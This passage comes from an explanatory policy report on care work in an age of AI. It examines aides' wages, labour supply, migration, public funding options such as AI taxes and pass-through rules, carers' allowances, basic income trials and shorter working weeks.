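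The elasticities affect only the size of the fall. The wage drops to $14.46 with elasticities of 0.2 for demand and 0.3 for supply, and to $16.72 with elasticities of 1 for demand and 2 for supply. In a free market, pay falls whenever supply grows more than demand. A minimum wage could prevent the fall, but then some applicants would not find work. Supply could grow this much without mass unemployment, since 20 percent of America's aides is only about 860,000 people.

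Where the government fixes the price of care, displaced workers would initially fill empty posts without lowering anyone's wage. In the example with 17 vacancies, a 20 percent increase in applicants would take the agency from 83 aides to 99. Pay would stay at $17.21, and nearly all the clients would get their care. But filling the vacancies would remove the government's most urgent reason to raise its price, so aides' pay could fall further behind that of other workers.

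This example leaves out the possibility that machines will become able to do direct care, which would limit aides' wages no matter how many clients there were.

### Jobs and pay up to late 2026

Demand for care has been strong. American health care and social assistance added 686,000 jobs in 2025, while the whole economy gained 116,000, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A "Balancing Act" in Which One Sector Did All the Balancing* (2026). Services for elderly and disabled people accounted for 281,000 of the sector's new jobs. The other sectors together lost about 570,000 jobs, but half of those losses (287,000) were federal job cuts that had little to do with AI. Early estimates can also be far off, as in January, when Roytburg (2026) reported that employers across the economy had added 584,000 jobs in 2025, five times the revised figure.

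Growth in the sector has since slowed. It added 470,500 jobs in the year to November 2026, according to Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026). In November it added 24,500 jobs, while total employment fell by 6,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

Aides' pay has risen too. PHI's *Direct Care Workers in the United States* (2025) reports that direct care workers, who include nursing assistants, earned a median of $17.36 an hour in 2024, up 21 percent after inflation since 2014. Pay rose by 23 percent in nursing homes, 26 percent in residential care homes and 28 percent in home care. The overall rise was smaller than any of these, probably in part because a larger share of workers are now in home care, which pays least. *Rising home care and falling wages* examines this shift to home care.

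These gains may have more to do with the market for low-paid work than with care, and they have not reached everyone. PHI's *Falling Behind* (2026) studied about 60,000 carers in a public program in Washington State, many of whom look after relatives. Their pay has fallen by 11 percent after inflation since 2020 and is now closer to the state's minimum wage. The workforce still grew by 41 percent over the study period, mainly because more family members joined. Most new carers who were not related to their clients left within a year.

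Childcare workers earn about as little as home health care workers. Older figures from EPI, an American think tank, put average pay at $13.51 an hour in early care and education and $13.81 in home health care, about half the average for all workers. Only a fifth of childcare workers had health insurance through their employer, compared with over half of all workers.

### Are displaced workers moving into care?

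Job totals cannot show whether people from occupations exposed to AI are moving into care work. In the year to November 2026, the information industry lost 109,000 jobs and finance lost 103,000, but the people who held them did not necessarily become aides. Wolf Street says many information workers moved to employers in other industries and do similar work there. Sen (2026), in *Health Care Can't Be the Only Job in Town. But It Is*, calls health care the most appealing option for job seekers, but that doesn't show how many of the people entering it came from occupations exposed to AI. A proper test would follow individual workers after they lost their jobs, and students after they gave up on computing or business degrees.

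In Folbre and colleagues' data for 2014 to 2019, people who left business services for care had earned much less than those who stayed, and were less likely to have been managers. Low-paid office workers therefore seem more likely to move into care than well-paid programmers.

Low pay is an obvious obstacle to recruitment. Someone on the median American wage would take a 30 percent cut to become an aide. British social care workers are nearly twice as likely to be poor as the average worker, according to research cited in IPC's *Evaluation of pay structures to support recruitment and retention in social care* (2026). That study, which covers Wales, also links young people's departures to the lack of career progression.

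Licensing requirements keep people out of the better-paid care jobs. A laid-off accountant needs years of study to become a nurse but can usually train as an aide in weeks or less. Displaced workers who need money soon will therefore compete mainly with aides and nursery staff, who are already the worst-paid care workers.

Few men do care work. In Budig and colleagues' data, 19 percent of women's jobs were in nurturant care but only 4 percent of men's. Low status and the association with mothering may put men off, though these figures don't show how much. Men's reluctance may limit the supply of care workers less than it seems, because many of the people AI displaces could be women. *When AI Met Gender*, by Seo and Chung, cites ILO predictions that jobs dominated by women are twice as likely to be replaced.

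### When software does the expert part

AI could also make skilled care jobs easier to enter. In *Expertise* (2025), the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that automation raises a job's pay when it removes the simple tasks, because fewer people can do the expert work that remains, and lowers pay when it removes the expert tasks, because more people can then do the job. In four decades of American data, they found that wages rose and employment fell where automation had removed simple tasks, and that the reverse happened where it had removed expert ones.

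The same software could raise one care worker's pay and lower another's. Suppose a program can examine a photograph of a wound, check the client's medicines and decide whether the client needs a doctor. A nurse loses some of the work that required her training. An aide who can use the program takes on part of the nurse's job, so she may be able to ask for higher pay. The employer pays less overall, and the gap between the two wages narrows.

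The law affects how much of a nurse's work an aide can do with the help of an AI program. If only nurses may assess wounds, the program just saves them time. If the state lets aides assess wounds under remote supervision, a nurse's licence loses some of its value. Nursing associations have an interest in opposing that change, but they could also reasonably object that an aide may not notice when the program is wrong.

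Automating an aide's simpler tasks, such as laundry and visit notes, would leave her more time for work that not everyone can do well, such as calming a frightened client or moving someone with a bad hip. That should raise her pay, but only if buyers of care recognize this work as expertise. Seo and Chung warn that automation can instead devalue work that people already regard as unskilled, and that turning carers' knowledge into training data could push down their pay. This is mainly an argument, not a measured effect on care wages.

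### Migration

Employers can also find carers abroad. According to a UK Government factsheet, international recruitment has driven the recent growth in England's social care workforce, and low pay and poor conditions make it harder to recruit and keep staff from within the UK. Hiring migrants lets employers fill posts without raising wages enough to attract British workers. Migrants also provide care that clients might otherwise not have received.

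In March 2024 the British government stopped new migrant care workers from bringing their families, and in July 2025 it ended overseas recruitment of care workers. England had 120,000 care vacancies when the second change was announced, according to UNISON's *Give care workers a £2,000 pay rise to help tackle workforce crisis* (2025). The union argued that employers would now have to make the job more attractive to British workers. They may be unable to because the public price of care is fixed, so more vacancies are the likelier result. Any effect on pay will be hard to detect because care wages are so close to the minimum wage, which rose by 6.7 percent in 2025.

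The United States has also tightened its immigration policy. In 2025 it ended a program that had let about half a million people from Cuba, Haiti, Nicaragua and Venezuela live and work in the country temporarily. Immigrants make up more than a quarter of its direct care workforce, so agencies in cities such as Miami could lose many aides at once. Health and social care jobs have grown more slowly since 2025. A shortage of migrants could explain this, but so could tighter public budgets, and national totals can't separate the two effects.

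Japan, by contrast, began letting more foreign care workers visit clients at home in April 2025. Previously, most could work only in facilities. This gives agencies more people to hire, but the change is too recent to tell whether it has filled many posts or held down wages. Japan's care workforce hardly grew in 2024, so even a few thousand extra recruits a year would be noticeable.

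## Public money for care services and care wages

Where a government buys most care, the price it pays limits how far carers' wages can rise. Several recent proposals would use gains from AI to raise that price or to buy more care. In August 2026 Alex Martin Richmond and Ronnie Chatterji, economists at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argued for doing both. OpenAI's *Understanding the Labor Market Through Real-World Usage Data* lists Chatterji as its chief economist and Richmond as a labor economist.

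### More teachers and longer visits

Richmond and Chatterji imagine kindergarten classes of six, longer medical appointments and regular therapy that most people can afford. They calculate that cutting American class sizes by 20 percent would take about 920,000 more teachers. At $100,000 each in annual pay and benefits, they would cost $92 billion a year.

A Tennessee experiment randomly assigned 11,571 students to classes of about 15 or 22. Students from the smaller classes were 1.8 percentage points more likely to be in college at age 20, from a baseline of 26.4 percent. The experiment needed few extra teachers, but when California reduced early-grade classes from about 30 to 20 in the late 1990s, schools had to hire many inexperienced and uncertified teachers, which offset some of the benefit.

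Richmond and Chatterji don't expect the market to provide this much care, because many of the people who need it cannot pay. They want more public funding, and contracts that stop providers from turning all the time AI saves into lower staffing or profit. For example, if software saved each of an agency's 100 aides half an hour a day, the agency would gain 50 hours a day. A contract could let it keep a third of that time to pay for the software and require it to give the rest to clients, which would make each of 400 daily visits five minutes longer. Electronic visit tracking could confirm the extra minutes, but not whether the aide spent them talking to her client.

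They also suggest paying for good results, such as fewer hospital stays. That gives agencies a reason to use the time well, but also a reason to avoid the frailest clients.

OpenAI has an interest in saying there will be other jobs for the people its products displace. According to The Decoder, its policy paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes that people who lose work to AI should be able to find jobs in childcare, eldercare, education and health. Richmond and Chatterji are more cautious, and acknowledge that training requirements and low pay would keep many displaced workers out of these jobs.

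### Care-led growth

The idea of creating jobs by spending on care predates the current concern about AI. The ILO's non-binding *Resolution concerning decent work and the care economy* (2024) gives the state "a primary responsibility" for providing and funding care. Its five aims are to recognize, reduce and redistribute unpaid care, to reward paid carers properly, and to give them representation.

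*Costs and benefits of investing in transformative care policy packages* (De Henau, 2022) estimates that, across 82 countries, universal childcare would require an extra 1.5 percent of GDP a year by 2035 and long-term care an extra 2.5 percent. Public spending on the two was 0.9 percent of GDP, so it would have to grow more than fivefold. The Decade of Healthy Ageing, a United Nations initiative, reports a total of $5.4 trillion a year with parental leave included, and up to 299 million jobs, which works out to about $18,000 a year per job.

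In an earlier study, *Stimulating OECD economies post-Covid by investing in care*, De Henau and Himmelweit (2020) compared spending on care with spending on construction, the usual choice when governments want to create jobs. They counted the jobs created directly, those at suppliers, and those created when the new workers spend their wages. For the same money, care produced 2.7 times as many jobs as construction in the UK and twice as many in the United States.

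Part of that advantage came from low pay and short hours. When the researchers assumed carers earned the same wages as builders, and counted full-time equivalents in the UK, the ratios fell to 1.6 and 1.4. Care still created more jobs because more of the money goes on staff and less on materials.

They also calculated what it would take to match Sweden, which spends the most on care among the eight countries they studied and pays carers 86 percent of its average wage. For the United States, this would cost 4.3 percent of GDP, or 2.4 percent after subtracting the extra income tax and social security contributions. Care wages would rise by 73 percent, and care employment would double.

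These estimates assume that the new carers would otherwise be out of work. At full employment, a government that hires a carer mostly takes her from another employer, and much of the tax she pays is not new revenue. The argument for care-led growth would therefore be stronger if AI caused high unemployment. The model also assumes that each million dollars of care requires as many workers as before, so with good care robots, the spending would create fewer jobs than the model predicts.

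Ai-jen Poo, an American labour organizer, told The Fuller Project in *Ai-jen Poo’s big idea* that care could become "the manufacturing of the AI era". Factory jobs were dangerous and badly paid in the 1930s, and she credits unions and federal policy with making them a route to the middle class. But factory workers also produced more each year, which gave their employers the money to pay them more. In care, most of the money for higher wages would have to come from families or taxpayers.

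### What $25 an hour would cost

The United States has about 4.4 million home health and personal care aides. Raising their pay from the median of $17.21 an hour to $25 would give a full-time aide an extra $16,200 a year. If all of them worked full time, the raise would cost about $71 billion a year.

| Compared with | Size | $71 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| American GDP | about $31 trillion | 0.2% |
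| All American health spending in 2024 | $5.3 trillion | 1.3% |
| Medicaid spending in 2024 | about $930 billion | 8% |

Many aides work part-time, so the true wage cost would be lower, at about $53 billion if they averaged 30 hours a week. Employers' payroll taxes would add almost 8 percent, and nursing assistants and nursery workers would probably want a raise too.

The country could easily afford this raise, but its public care programs would need more money to pay for it. De Henau and Himmelweit put American public spending on childcare and adult care at 0.93 percent of GDP in 2013. Paying for the whole raise publicly would increase a budget of that size by about a quarter. Federal policy is moving toward lower spending. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the 2025 budget law would reduce federal Medicaid spending by roughly $900 billion over ten years, which averages more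 per year than the raise would cost.

Governments also have to choose between raising aides' pay and funding more care. At the current wage, $71 billion would pay for about two million more full-time aides, if that many people would take the job. Spending it all on raises would not directly add hours of care, but it should help agencies fill vacancies and keep the aides they have.

### Free childcare

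Taxpayers fund a universal service, and every family can use it, whatever its income. In November 2025 New Mexico became the first American state to offer free childcare to families at all income levels. The state pays higher rates to providers that start their staff at $18 an hour or more. Much of the money it spends on young children comes from oil and gas, partly through a trust fund.

Care was already free for a family of four earning up to about $129,000, so the change directly benefited families earning more than that. Free care is also worth little to a family that cannot find a place. When the state announced the policy, it expected to need about 5,000 more childcare workers.

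In 1997 Quebec began offering childcare for five Canadian dollars a day. Michael Baker, Jonathan Gruber and Kevin Milligan found in 2008 that the program raised employment among mothers in two-parent families by 7.7 percentage points. They also found that children became more anxious and aggressive and parenting became more hostile. In a follow-up, the same economists found that some of the harm lasted, with worse health and more crime among teenagers who had been eligible for the program.

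These results cover all eligible children, including those who would otherwise have been at home with a parent. Other research found that children from disadvantaged families benefited. Low quality may explain some of the harm, since a 2005 assessment rated only about a quarter of Quebec's childcare settings as good. The province lowered the price of childcare faster than it improved the quality, and any government that tries to create places quickly runs the same risk.

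### Wage floors

Employers initially pay for a minimum wage increase, but they may pass the cost on to clients or the government, or absorb it by accepting lower profits or cutting staff. Krista Ruffini studied how changes in American minimum wages affected nursing homes. Higher minimums reduced staff turnover, and inspectors found fewer violations. She estimated that a 10 percent increase would prevent about 15,000 deaths a year among residents.

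That is a very large effect for a policy that raises most aides' pay only slightly, so the number of deaths is less certain than the direction of the result. Residents plausibly benefit when the same person looks after them for longer. The homes stayed profitable partly by attracting more privately paying residents and charging them more, which a home care agency whose clients are all on Medicaid cannot do.

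The Employment Rights Act 2025 allows the government to create a body in which unions and employers negotiate minimum pay and conditions for adult social care in England. The government has set aside £500 million for the first agreement, which it plans to bring in from 2028. That is roughly £310 for each of about 1.6 million posts, which would close only a small part of the pay gap with comparable NHS staff.

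### Making public money reach workers

Governments can also pay workers a supplement. Since 2022, Washington, DC, has had a fund to raise early educators' pay, financed by a tax increase on high earners. At first it paid them up to $14,000 a year. Mathematica, a research firm, estimated that the fund had increased employment by 219 educators, or about 7 percent, after two years. The fund's main purpose was to raise pay, and most of the money went to people who already had these jobs, so it was an expensive way to recruit staff. In 2024 the mayor proposed abolishing the fund to balance the budget. The council kept it but cut its funding. Workers have less reason to stay if they can't count on the supplement from year to year.

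A pass-through rule requires employers to spend a set share of public money on their workers. Without one, a bigger Medicaid budget may barely raise pay. Reagan Baughman and Kristin Smith found in 2010 that state pass-through rules had raised direct care workers' wages by as much as 12 percent.

In 2024 the federal government adopted a rule giving states until 2030 to ensure that 80 percent of Medicaid payments for certain home care services went to workers' pay and benefits. Suppose an agency receives $30 an hour and spends $18.53 of it on its aide, including payroll tax. The rule would raise the aide's share to $24 and leave $6 for supervision, training, software and office expenses. A large agency might be able to operate on that, but a small rural one could close. A smaller required share or a higher Medicaid payment rate would reduce that risk.

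### Staffing standards

Minimum staffing rules give residents more staff time, but the home has to cover the extra cost unless a public payer raises the rate it pays. A 2024 federal rule would have required American nursing homes to provide at least 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, which is at least 44 eight-hour shifts a day for a home with 100 residents. The government estimated the cost at $43 billion over ten years but did not provide funding to match. A court struck down the main requirements in 2025, and the government later repealed them.

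A staffing standard limits how far a care home can cut staff when AI saves time. But homes that cannot recruit enough staff to meet the standard may close beds, leaving some people without care. A fixed standard also gives homes less reason to adopt labour-saving machines, even when they work well. Japan's conditional exemptions avoid some of this problem but require good inspections.

### Taxing AI to pay for it

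Most care funding depends on taxes on people's earnings, and AI could reduce that revenue as more people need care. The ILO's *A moment of choice* (2026) warns that social security contributions may decline and that income and corporate tax receipts may also come under pressure. It notes growing discussion of taxes on robots and digital profits.

A bill in the US House of Representatives would tax AI companies to fund jobs, including some in child and elder care. Companies would pay a percentage of either the value of the tokens (small units of text or other data) their models process or their AI revenue, whichever tax was higher. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports starting rates of 2 percent for tokens and 3 percent for revenue, which would rise if unemployment went above 5 percent. According to PolicyRisk, grants would go to public bodies and nonprofits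 in 17 areas of work, and only for jobs in which a person performs the main duties.

At 3 percent, the tax would pay for the $25 wage only if AI revenue reached $2.4 trillion a year. If the companies had $200 billion of taxable revenue, the tax would raise $6 billion. Spending all of that on wages would give every full-time aide an extra 66 cents an hour and leave nothing for the other 16 areas.

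The variable rate suits an emergency jobs program better than a permanent pay rise. If unemployment fell, the rate would fall too, but aides would still expect their higher wages.

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas and the bill's lead sponsor, argues in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026) that the present tax system rewards automation because employers pay tax on wages but not on AI. He accepts that an AI tax may slow adoption and sees that as partly a benefit, because it gives workers time to adapt. But slower adoption would also mean smaller productivity gains to spend on care.

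Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to tax because there may be no sale. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, the company running such a model would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. A company could say it installed the model to improve its service and that the layoffs were unrelated.

Michel (2026), in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, argues that taxing AI would hurt the workers the tax is meant to help, because new equipment makes workers more productive and so raises their pay. The Cato Institute (2026) cites a review suggesting that 1 percent more capital per worker raises wages by about 3 percent. That seems about ten times too high, since a standard growth model, in which capital earns a third of income, implies a rise of about 0.3 percent. More equipment may still raise pay in many jobs, but aides use little of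 it, so their pay would rise mainly because their employers have to compete with higher wages elsewhere, as in Baumol's model.

Some AI executives support a tax. Osmonbekov reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, has suggested that the government could take 3 percent of revenue from the use of AI models and redistribute it. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* that the company has also committed an initial $200 million to research on AI's economic effects.

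The public could also own part of the AI industry. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in them. According to Quartz, OpenAI's policy paper suggests creating a national wealth fund, partly financed by AI companies, and shifting taxes from wages to profits and investment returns.

A fund that earned 4 percent a year after inflation would need about $1.8 trillion to pay for the $25 wage indefinitely. New Mexico has saved money from a boom and spent it on care, but it could tax oil and gas at the well. An AI company's value depends on future profits that it may never make. If the fund held mostly AI shares, a market crash could cut care budgets just as other tax revenue fell.

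State taxes are easier to avoid than federal ones. A California health workers' union proposed a tax on billionaires to offset federal cuts to health funding, and later offered to lower the rate from 5 to 2 percent. Governor Gavin Newsom still objected that entrepreneurs would leave the state, according to the Tax Policy Center's *AI Wealth, Family Credits, And Billionaire Taxes*.

### Cash, looser rules and faster automation

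Public care services do not suit every family. A nursery that closes at six does not help a mother who works nights, and some parents would rather pay a grandmother. Cash lets families choose their care, so the government does not have to define good care. But cash does not guarantee that a nearby provider will have a place, and an old person with dementia may be unable to compare agencies or notice that one is cheating him.

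Cash, such as a basic income, could also support people who lose their jobs without pushing them into care work. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, Chan, Bales and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) reviewed research on people who do not work or do not need to. They report that losing a job harms people beyond the loss of income and that most lottery winners keep working, and they conclude that income transfers alone are not enough. But they also find that people do much better when they have chosen their situation, and that state-provided jobs in the Gulf countries carry a risk of dependency. These findings support offering care jobs to people who want them more than steering unemployed people into care.

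Supporters of deregulation would lower childcare prices rather than subsidise them. Diana Thomas and Devon Gorry estimated in 2015 that allowing one more infant per worker would reduce the cost of American childcare by 9 to 20 percent, at no cost to taxpayers. Joseph Hotz and Mo Xiao found in 2011 that stricter limits on children per worker reduced the number of childcare centres, mainly in poorer areas, and improved quality in richer ones. Strict rules may therefore help families who can afford better care at the expense of those who cannot.

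A nursery could use the savings from looser staffing ratios to raise wages. But nothing would require the owner to share those savings with staff or parents, and each child would get less of a worker's time. Looser licensing would let more people into care jobs, including people whose office jobs AI had eliminated. That would ease shortages but probably lower pay for the workers whom a licence now protects.

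Faster automation could also ease shortages. If machines saved 10 percent of aides' hours, they would free the equivalent of 440,000 of the 4.4 million aides, more than half the officially projected growth in aide jobs over ten years. Money spent on research might then help more people than the same money spent on wages. But sensors and software have so far saved only a few percent of the time in a care shift, and no robot can yet wash and dress a frail person without human help. A government that waited for such a robot would leave people without care.

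*Beyond Underpaid Women and Robots* (Boydell and Surianarain, 2023) argues that countries should invest in care work and technology together, and that they need not choose between cheap labour and automation. The two aims are compatible because higher wages give agencies more reason to buy labour-saving machines.

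## Money and time for people who care for their families

Public services help families who want someone else to provide care. Governments can also support relatives who provide it themselves by paying them, protecting their pensions or giving them time off work. How well these policies work depends partly on who should provide the care.

### Three models of work and care

In *After the Family Wage* (1994), the American philosopher Nancy Fraser compared three replacements for the old arrangement in which a man earned and his wife looked after everyone. Under the "universal breadwinner" model, the state funds nurseries and eldercare so that women can have the same careers as men. Under "caregiver parity", women still do most of the care, but allowances, pension credits and flexible jobs keep them from being poorer for it. Under the "universal caregiver" model, employers design every job for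 someone who also cares for a family, and the working week is shorter for everyone.

Fraser thought the breadwinner model would leave women short of free time, because services cannot take over all care and men would have no reason to do more of it. She thought caregiver parity would leave carers with lower incomes and less influence outside the home. She preferred the universal caregiver model, which would "make women's current life-patterns the norm for everyone".

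The breadwinner model is based on the assumption that a good life includes a career, and that other people can do much of the caring. Caregiver parity is based on the idea that looking after your mother can be as worthwhile as a job. Under the universal caregiver model, the assumption is that nearly everyone is better off doing some paid work and some caring. That would not suit a surgeon who wants to operate all week or a father who wants to stay at home.

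### Wages for housework

By the time Fraser's article appeared, feminists had been arguing for 20 years about whether housework should be paid. Selma James, Mariarosa Dalla Costa and Silvia Federici were among the founders of the Wages for Housework campaign, which began in 1972. They argued that employers depended on housewives, who fed and raised workers without pay. In 1975 Federici wrote that a wage would show that housework was work, not part of a woman's nature, so women could refuse to do it.

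Angela Davis objected in 1981 that many Black American women had done housework for pay for generations, as servants, and that the pay had brought them neither respect nor freedom from housework. She wanted society to take over the work by sending well-paid teams from home to home with advanced cleaning machines. Other critics feared that a wage would give husbands and governments an excuse to leave the work to women.

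Both sides could be right, because a payment can help a woman who is already caring and also discourage her from taking a job. Which effect is larger depends on the size of the payment and on whether she loses it if she works or uses a nursery.

### What carers' allowances pay

Germany's long-term care insurance offers a choice between cash and professional services at home. People qualify if their care grade is at least 2 on a scale of five. The cash goes to the person who needs care, who can pass it on tax-free to a relative, friend or neighbour (beta Institut, *Pflegegeld Pflegeversicherung*, 2026). The monthly amounts below come from beta Institut's *Leistungen der Pflegeversicherung je nach Pflegegrad* (2026). The last column shows how many hours of care a week the cash would cover at Germany's minimum wage of €13.90 an hour.

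| Care grade | Cash | Services, up to | Hours a week at the minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | €347 | €796 | 6 |
| 3 | €599 | €1,497 | 10 |
| 4 | €800 | €1,859 | 13 |
| 5 | €990 | €2,299 | 16 |

A daughter who spends 30 hours a week caring for a mother at grade 3 gets at most €4.60 an hour, which recognizes her work but doesn't amount to a wage. The insurance pays less than half as much when the family provides the care, which saves public money by leaving more of the cost with relatives.

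Medicaid pays some Americans a wage to care for a relative. The person who needs care must qualify for Medicaid and for help at home, and states differ on whether they pay spouses or the parents of young children. At the median aide's wage, a relative working 20 hours a week would earn about $1,490 a month before tax. In a trial in Arkansas around 2000, researchers randomly assigned about 2,000 Medicaid clients to usual agency care or to a budget they could spend on hiring relatives. Family carers of clients with a budget reported less physical, emotional and financial strain.

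The effect of paying family carers on their employment is clearest for childcare. Finland pays parents who keep a child under three out of public day care, and about nine in ten recipients are mothers. Some municipalities add a supplement, so researchers can compare places and years with different payments. Tuomas Kosonen estimated in 2014 that an extra €100 a month reduced mothers' employment by about 3 percent. In 2023 Jonathan Gruber, Kristiina Huttunen and Kosonen found that the payments also lowered mothers' employment in the long run, and that children did worse on early cognitive tests and were more likely to commit crimes as teenagers.

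Gruber had also worked on the Quebec study, in which cheap childcare seemed to harm children. The most likely explanation for the different results is that Finnish nurseries were better than the places Quebec created in a hurry. Finnish parents also lose the payment if they use public day care, which makes going back to work less worthwhile financially.

Evidence on how eldercare allowances affect carers' paid work is mixed. Johannes Geyer and Thorben Korfhage estimated in 2015 that raising the cash benefit from Germany's long-term care insurance would reduce carers' paid work, while raising the benefit provided as care services would increase it slightly. In a later study of the insurance's introduction in 1995, they found that men who lived with someone needing care worked less afterwards, but women did not. Many of the women may already have given up paid work to provide care.

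### Pension credits

A carer who leaves work also loses part of her pension. In Germany, the care insurance pays pension contributions for anyone who looks after a person at care grade 2 or above for at least ten hours a week, spread over two or more days. To qualify, the carer can do no more than 30 hours of paid work a week. The contribution depends on the care grade and on whether the family takes cash or services, and reaches about €740 a month, according to the German health ministry's *Erläuterungen Maßnahmen Pflegeneuordnungsgesetz* (2026), a summary of a planned reform. A year at the top rate adds just under €40 a month to the carer's eventual pension.

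Credits reduce poverty in old age but give a carer no money now, so they are unlikely to persuade many people to leave a job. The 30-hour limit could still discourage some from working more, because a carer who goes from 30 to 32 hours a week loses the whole contribution even though her mother needs the same help.

Credits are also easy to cut, because carers will not feel the loss for years. The ministry's June 2026 draft would have reduced new contributions to 70 percent from 2027, saving €1.8 billion in the first year. The cabinet dropped the cut in September, according to vorwärts' *Pflegereform 2026* (2026). Vorwärts is the newspaper of the SPD, the governing party that opposed the cut. Rhein-Zeitung's *Koalition entschärft umstrittene Pflegereform* (2026) reports that the coalition agreed in early December to soften the bill further.

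The cabinet's bill also combines two of Fraser's models. From 2028, workers would pay extra to insure a spouse with little or no income, which would encourage both partners to earn. Couples would be exempt if that spouse was caring for a relative at home.

### What people did with $1,000 a month

A basic income supports carers without requiring them to prove how many hours of care they provide, and it doesn't stop when they take a job. But people who care for no one receive the same amount. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost roughly $3.2 trillion a year, about 45 times as much as raising aides' pay to $25 an hour.

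The most detailed American evidence comes from *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024). Two charities in Texas and Illinois gave 1,000 randomly chosen people $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 got $50 a month. The larger payments raised the average household's income by about 40 percent. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had low incomes, and more than half had children.

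Recipients worked 1.3 hours a week less than the control group, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Employment fell by about four percentage points. These effects did not differ significantly between men and women, so the trial gives little support to the fear that a basic income would mainly lead women to leave paid work.

Participants also kept time diaries on a phone app, recording what they did in 15-minute intervals. Most of the extra time went to leisure, travel other than commuting, and miscellaneous activities. Childcare did not increase, and the results were precise enough to rule out even small changes. Time spent with children did not change meaningfully either. The app measured this separately by asking whom people were with, so it included activities that might count as leisure, such as an afternoon in the park with a child.

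Averages can hide how much the money mattered to some families. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* describes Bethany, who left her job to teach her three children at home, and Nathan, who halved his 50-hour week to be with his four-year-old son. Single parents worked 2.8 hours a week less than those in the control group, but the researchers compared so many groups that this difference could be due to chance.

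Parents may also have used the money to change how they cared for their children rather than to spend more time caring for them. Krause, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) found in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* that parents in the trial reported supervising their children more closely and spent 12.6 percent more on things such as children's clothes. The poorest parents seemed to use more paid childcare, though this result is also uncertain. Krause and colleagues also describe Baby's First Years, a trial in which 400 mothers of newborns got $333 a month and 600 got $20. Mothers who got the larger sum spent more time with their children over the first three years. The money came when a baby needed the most care, on a debit card labelled "4MyBaby", and either the timing or the label could explain why the two trials had different results.

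The $1,000 trial shows much less about eldercare. Few people under 40 have frail parents, and the charities left out households that received Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor people who are old or disabled. This excluded many homes where somebody needed daily help.

Cash paid to each adult also gives a full-time carer her own income. Chan and colleagues found that people who depend financially on a spouse can have more trouble leaving an unhappy relationship, and are vulnerable if the support ends. An allowance that a mother passes on to her daughter makes the daughter dependent in a similar way, because the mother can stop paying. But having one's own money may cause friction between partners. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Spillovers* reports that recipients in the $1,000 trial trusted their partners less and were less likely to say they were happy together, though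 their households were no less stable.

### Shorter hours and longer leave

Shorter working hours fit Fraser's universal caregiver model best, because they give time to everyone, including men who would not apply for a carer's allowance. In 2022, 61 British companies with about 2,900 staff tried a four-day week at full pay for six months. The time men spent looking after children rose by 27 percent, compared with 13 percent for women.

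These percentages make the change look bigger than it was. If a father starts with 7 hours of childcare a week and a mother with 14, the American averages for 2011, he adds 1.9 hours and she adds 1.8. His share of their combined childcare rises from 33 to 36 percent. The companies had volunteered to take part, the figures come from employees' own reports, and there was no control group.

In a Swedish trial with a stronger design, researchers randomly assigned 33 public-sector workplaces either to cut hours by a quarter at full pay or to keep their usual hours. Helena Schiller and colleagues reported in 2018 that staff with shorter hours spent more time on housework and hobbies on workdays. Shorter hours therefore seem to increase unpaid work somewhat, but by less than the time freed.

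Leave goes to people with a specific reason to need it, so it should lead to care more reliably. American federal law gives many workers 12 weeks of unpaid leave a year to look after a new child or a seriously ill close relative, if their employer has at least 50 staff. German employees can take up to six months off to care for a relative, or work part-time for up to two years, but the state offers them an interest-free loan instead of replacing their lost pay. Such leave is easiest to take for people whose partners earn more, who are usually women.

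Reserving leave for fathers can change how couples divide paid work and housework. When Quebec set aside five weeks for fathers in 2006, the share taking leave more than tripled. Ankita Patnaik found in 2019 that these fathers were still doing more housework years later, and that the mothers were doing more paid work. In Sweden, fathers took the month reserved for them, but a 2013 study found that they did not later take a larger share of the days off to look after sick children.

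Paid leave may also help older people stay at home. Kanika Arora and Douglas Wolf estimated in 2018 that California's program had reduced the share of older people in nursing homes by about 11 percent. That estimate seems too large, since the program paid for only six weeks of leave at the time and about nine in ten claims were for new babies.

### If people need to work less

If AI eliminates many jobs, the universal breadwinner model becomes harder to achieve, because it requires enough work for everyone. An allowance that draws mothers out of employment does less economic harm if they have few jobs to leave. But if women take the allowances while men compete for the remaining jobs, caregiver parity could return families to something like the arrangement Fraser wanted to replace.

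Sharing out the remaining work avoids this, and some politicians have proposed it. In June 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders told the podcaster Joe Rogan that workers should receive the gains from AI as a four-day week, which would give them more time with their families. A report by his Senate staff that October called for a 32-hour week without loss of pay. OpenAI's 2026 policy paper also suggested trials of a 32-hour week.

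To produce as much in four days as in five, a worker has to produce 25 percent more per hour. AI could make that possible in an office, but aides cannot speed up tasks like washing people that much. Giving America's 4.4 million aides a four-day week without reducing care would take about 1.1 million more aides, if all worked full-time. Without those additional aides, families would have to provide a lot of care themselves.

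People who work less may not spend the extra time on care. Mark Aguiar, Erik Hurst and Loukas Karabarbounis found in 2013 that about half the working time Americans lost in the Great Recession went to leisure, mainly sleep and television. About 30 percent went to work around the home, and a much smaller share to childcare. People who lose their jobs may be too worried or depressed to take on more care, so a planned cut in hours could lead to more of it. But the $1,000 trial found no increase in childcare among people who had chosen to work less.

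Distance makes family care harder for a minority. A 2015 analysis by *The New York Times* found that the typical American adult lived 18 miles from their mother, but about a fifth lived more than a couple of hours' drive away. Other older people have no close family to help them. Ashton Verdery and Rachel Margolis estimated in 2017 that about one in 15 Americans aged 55 or over had no living spouse or biological child.

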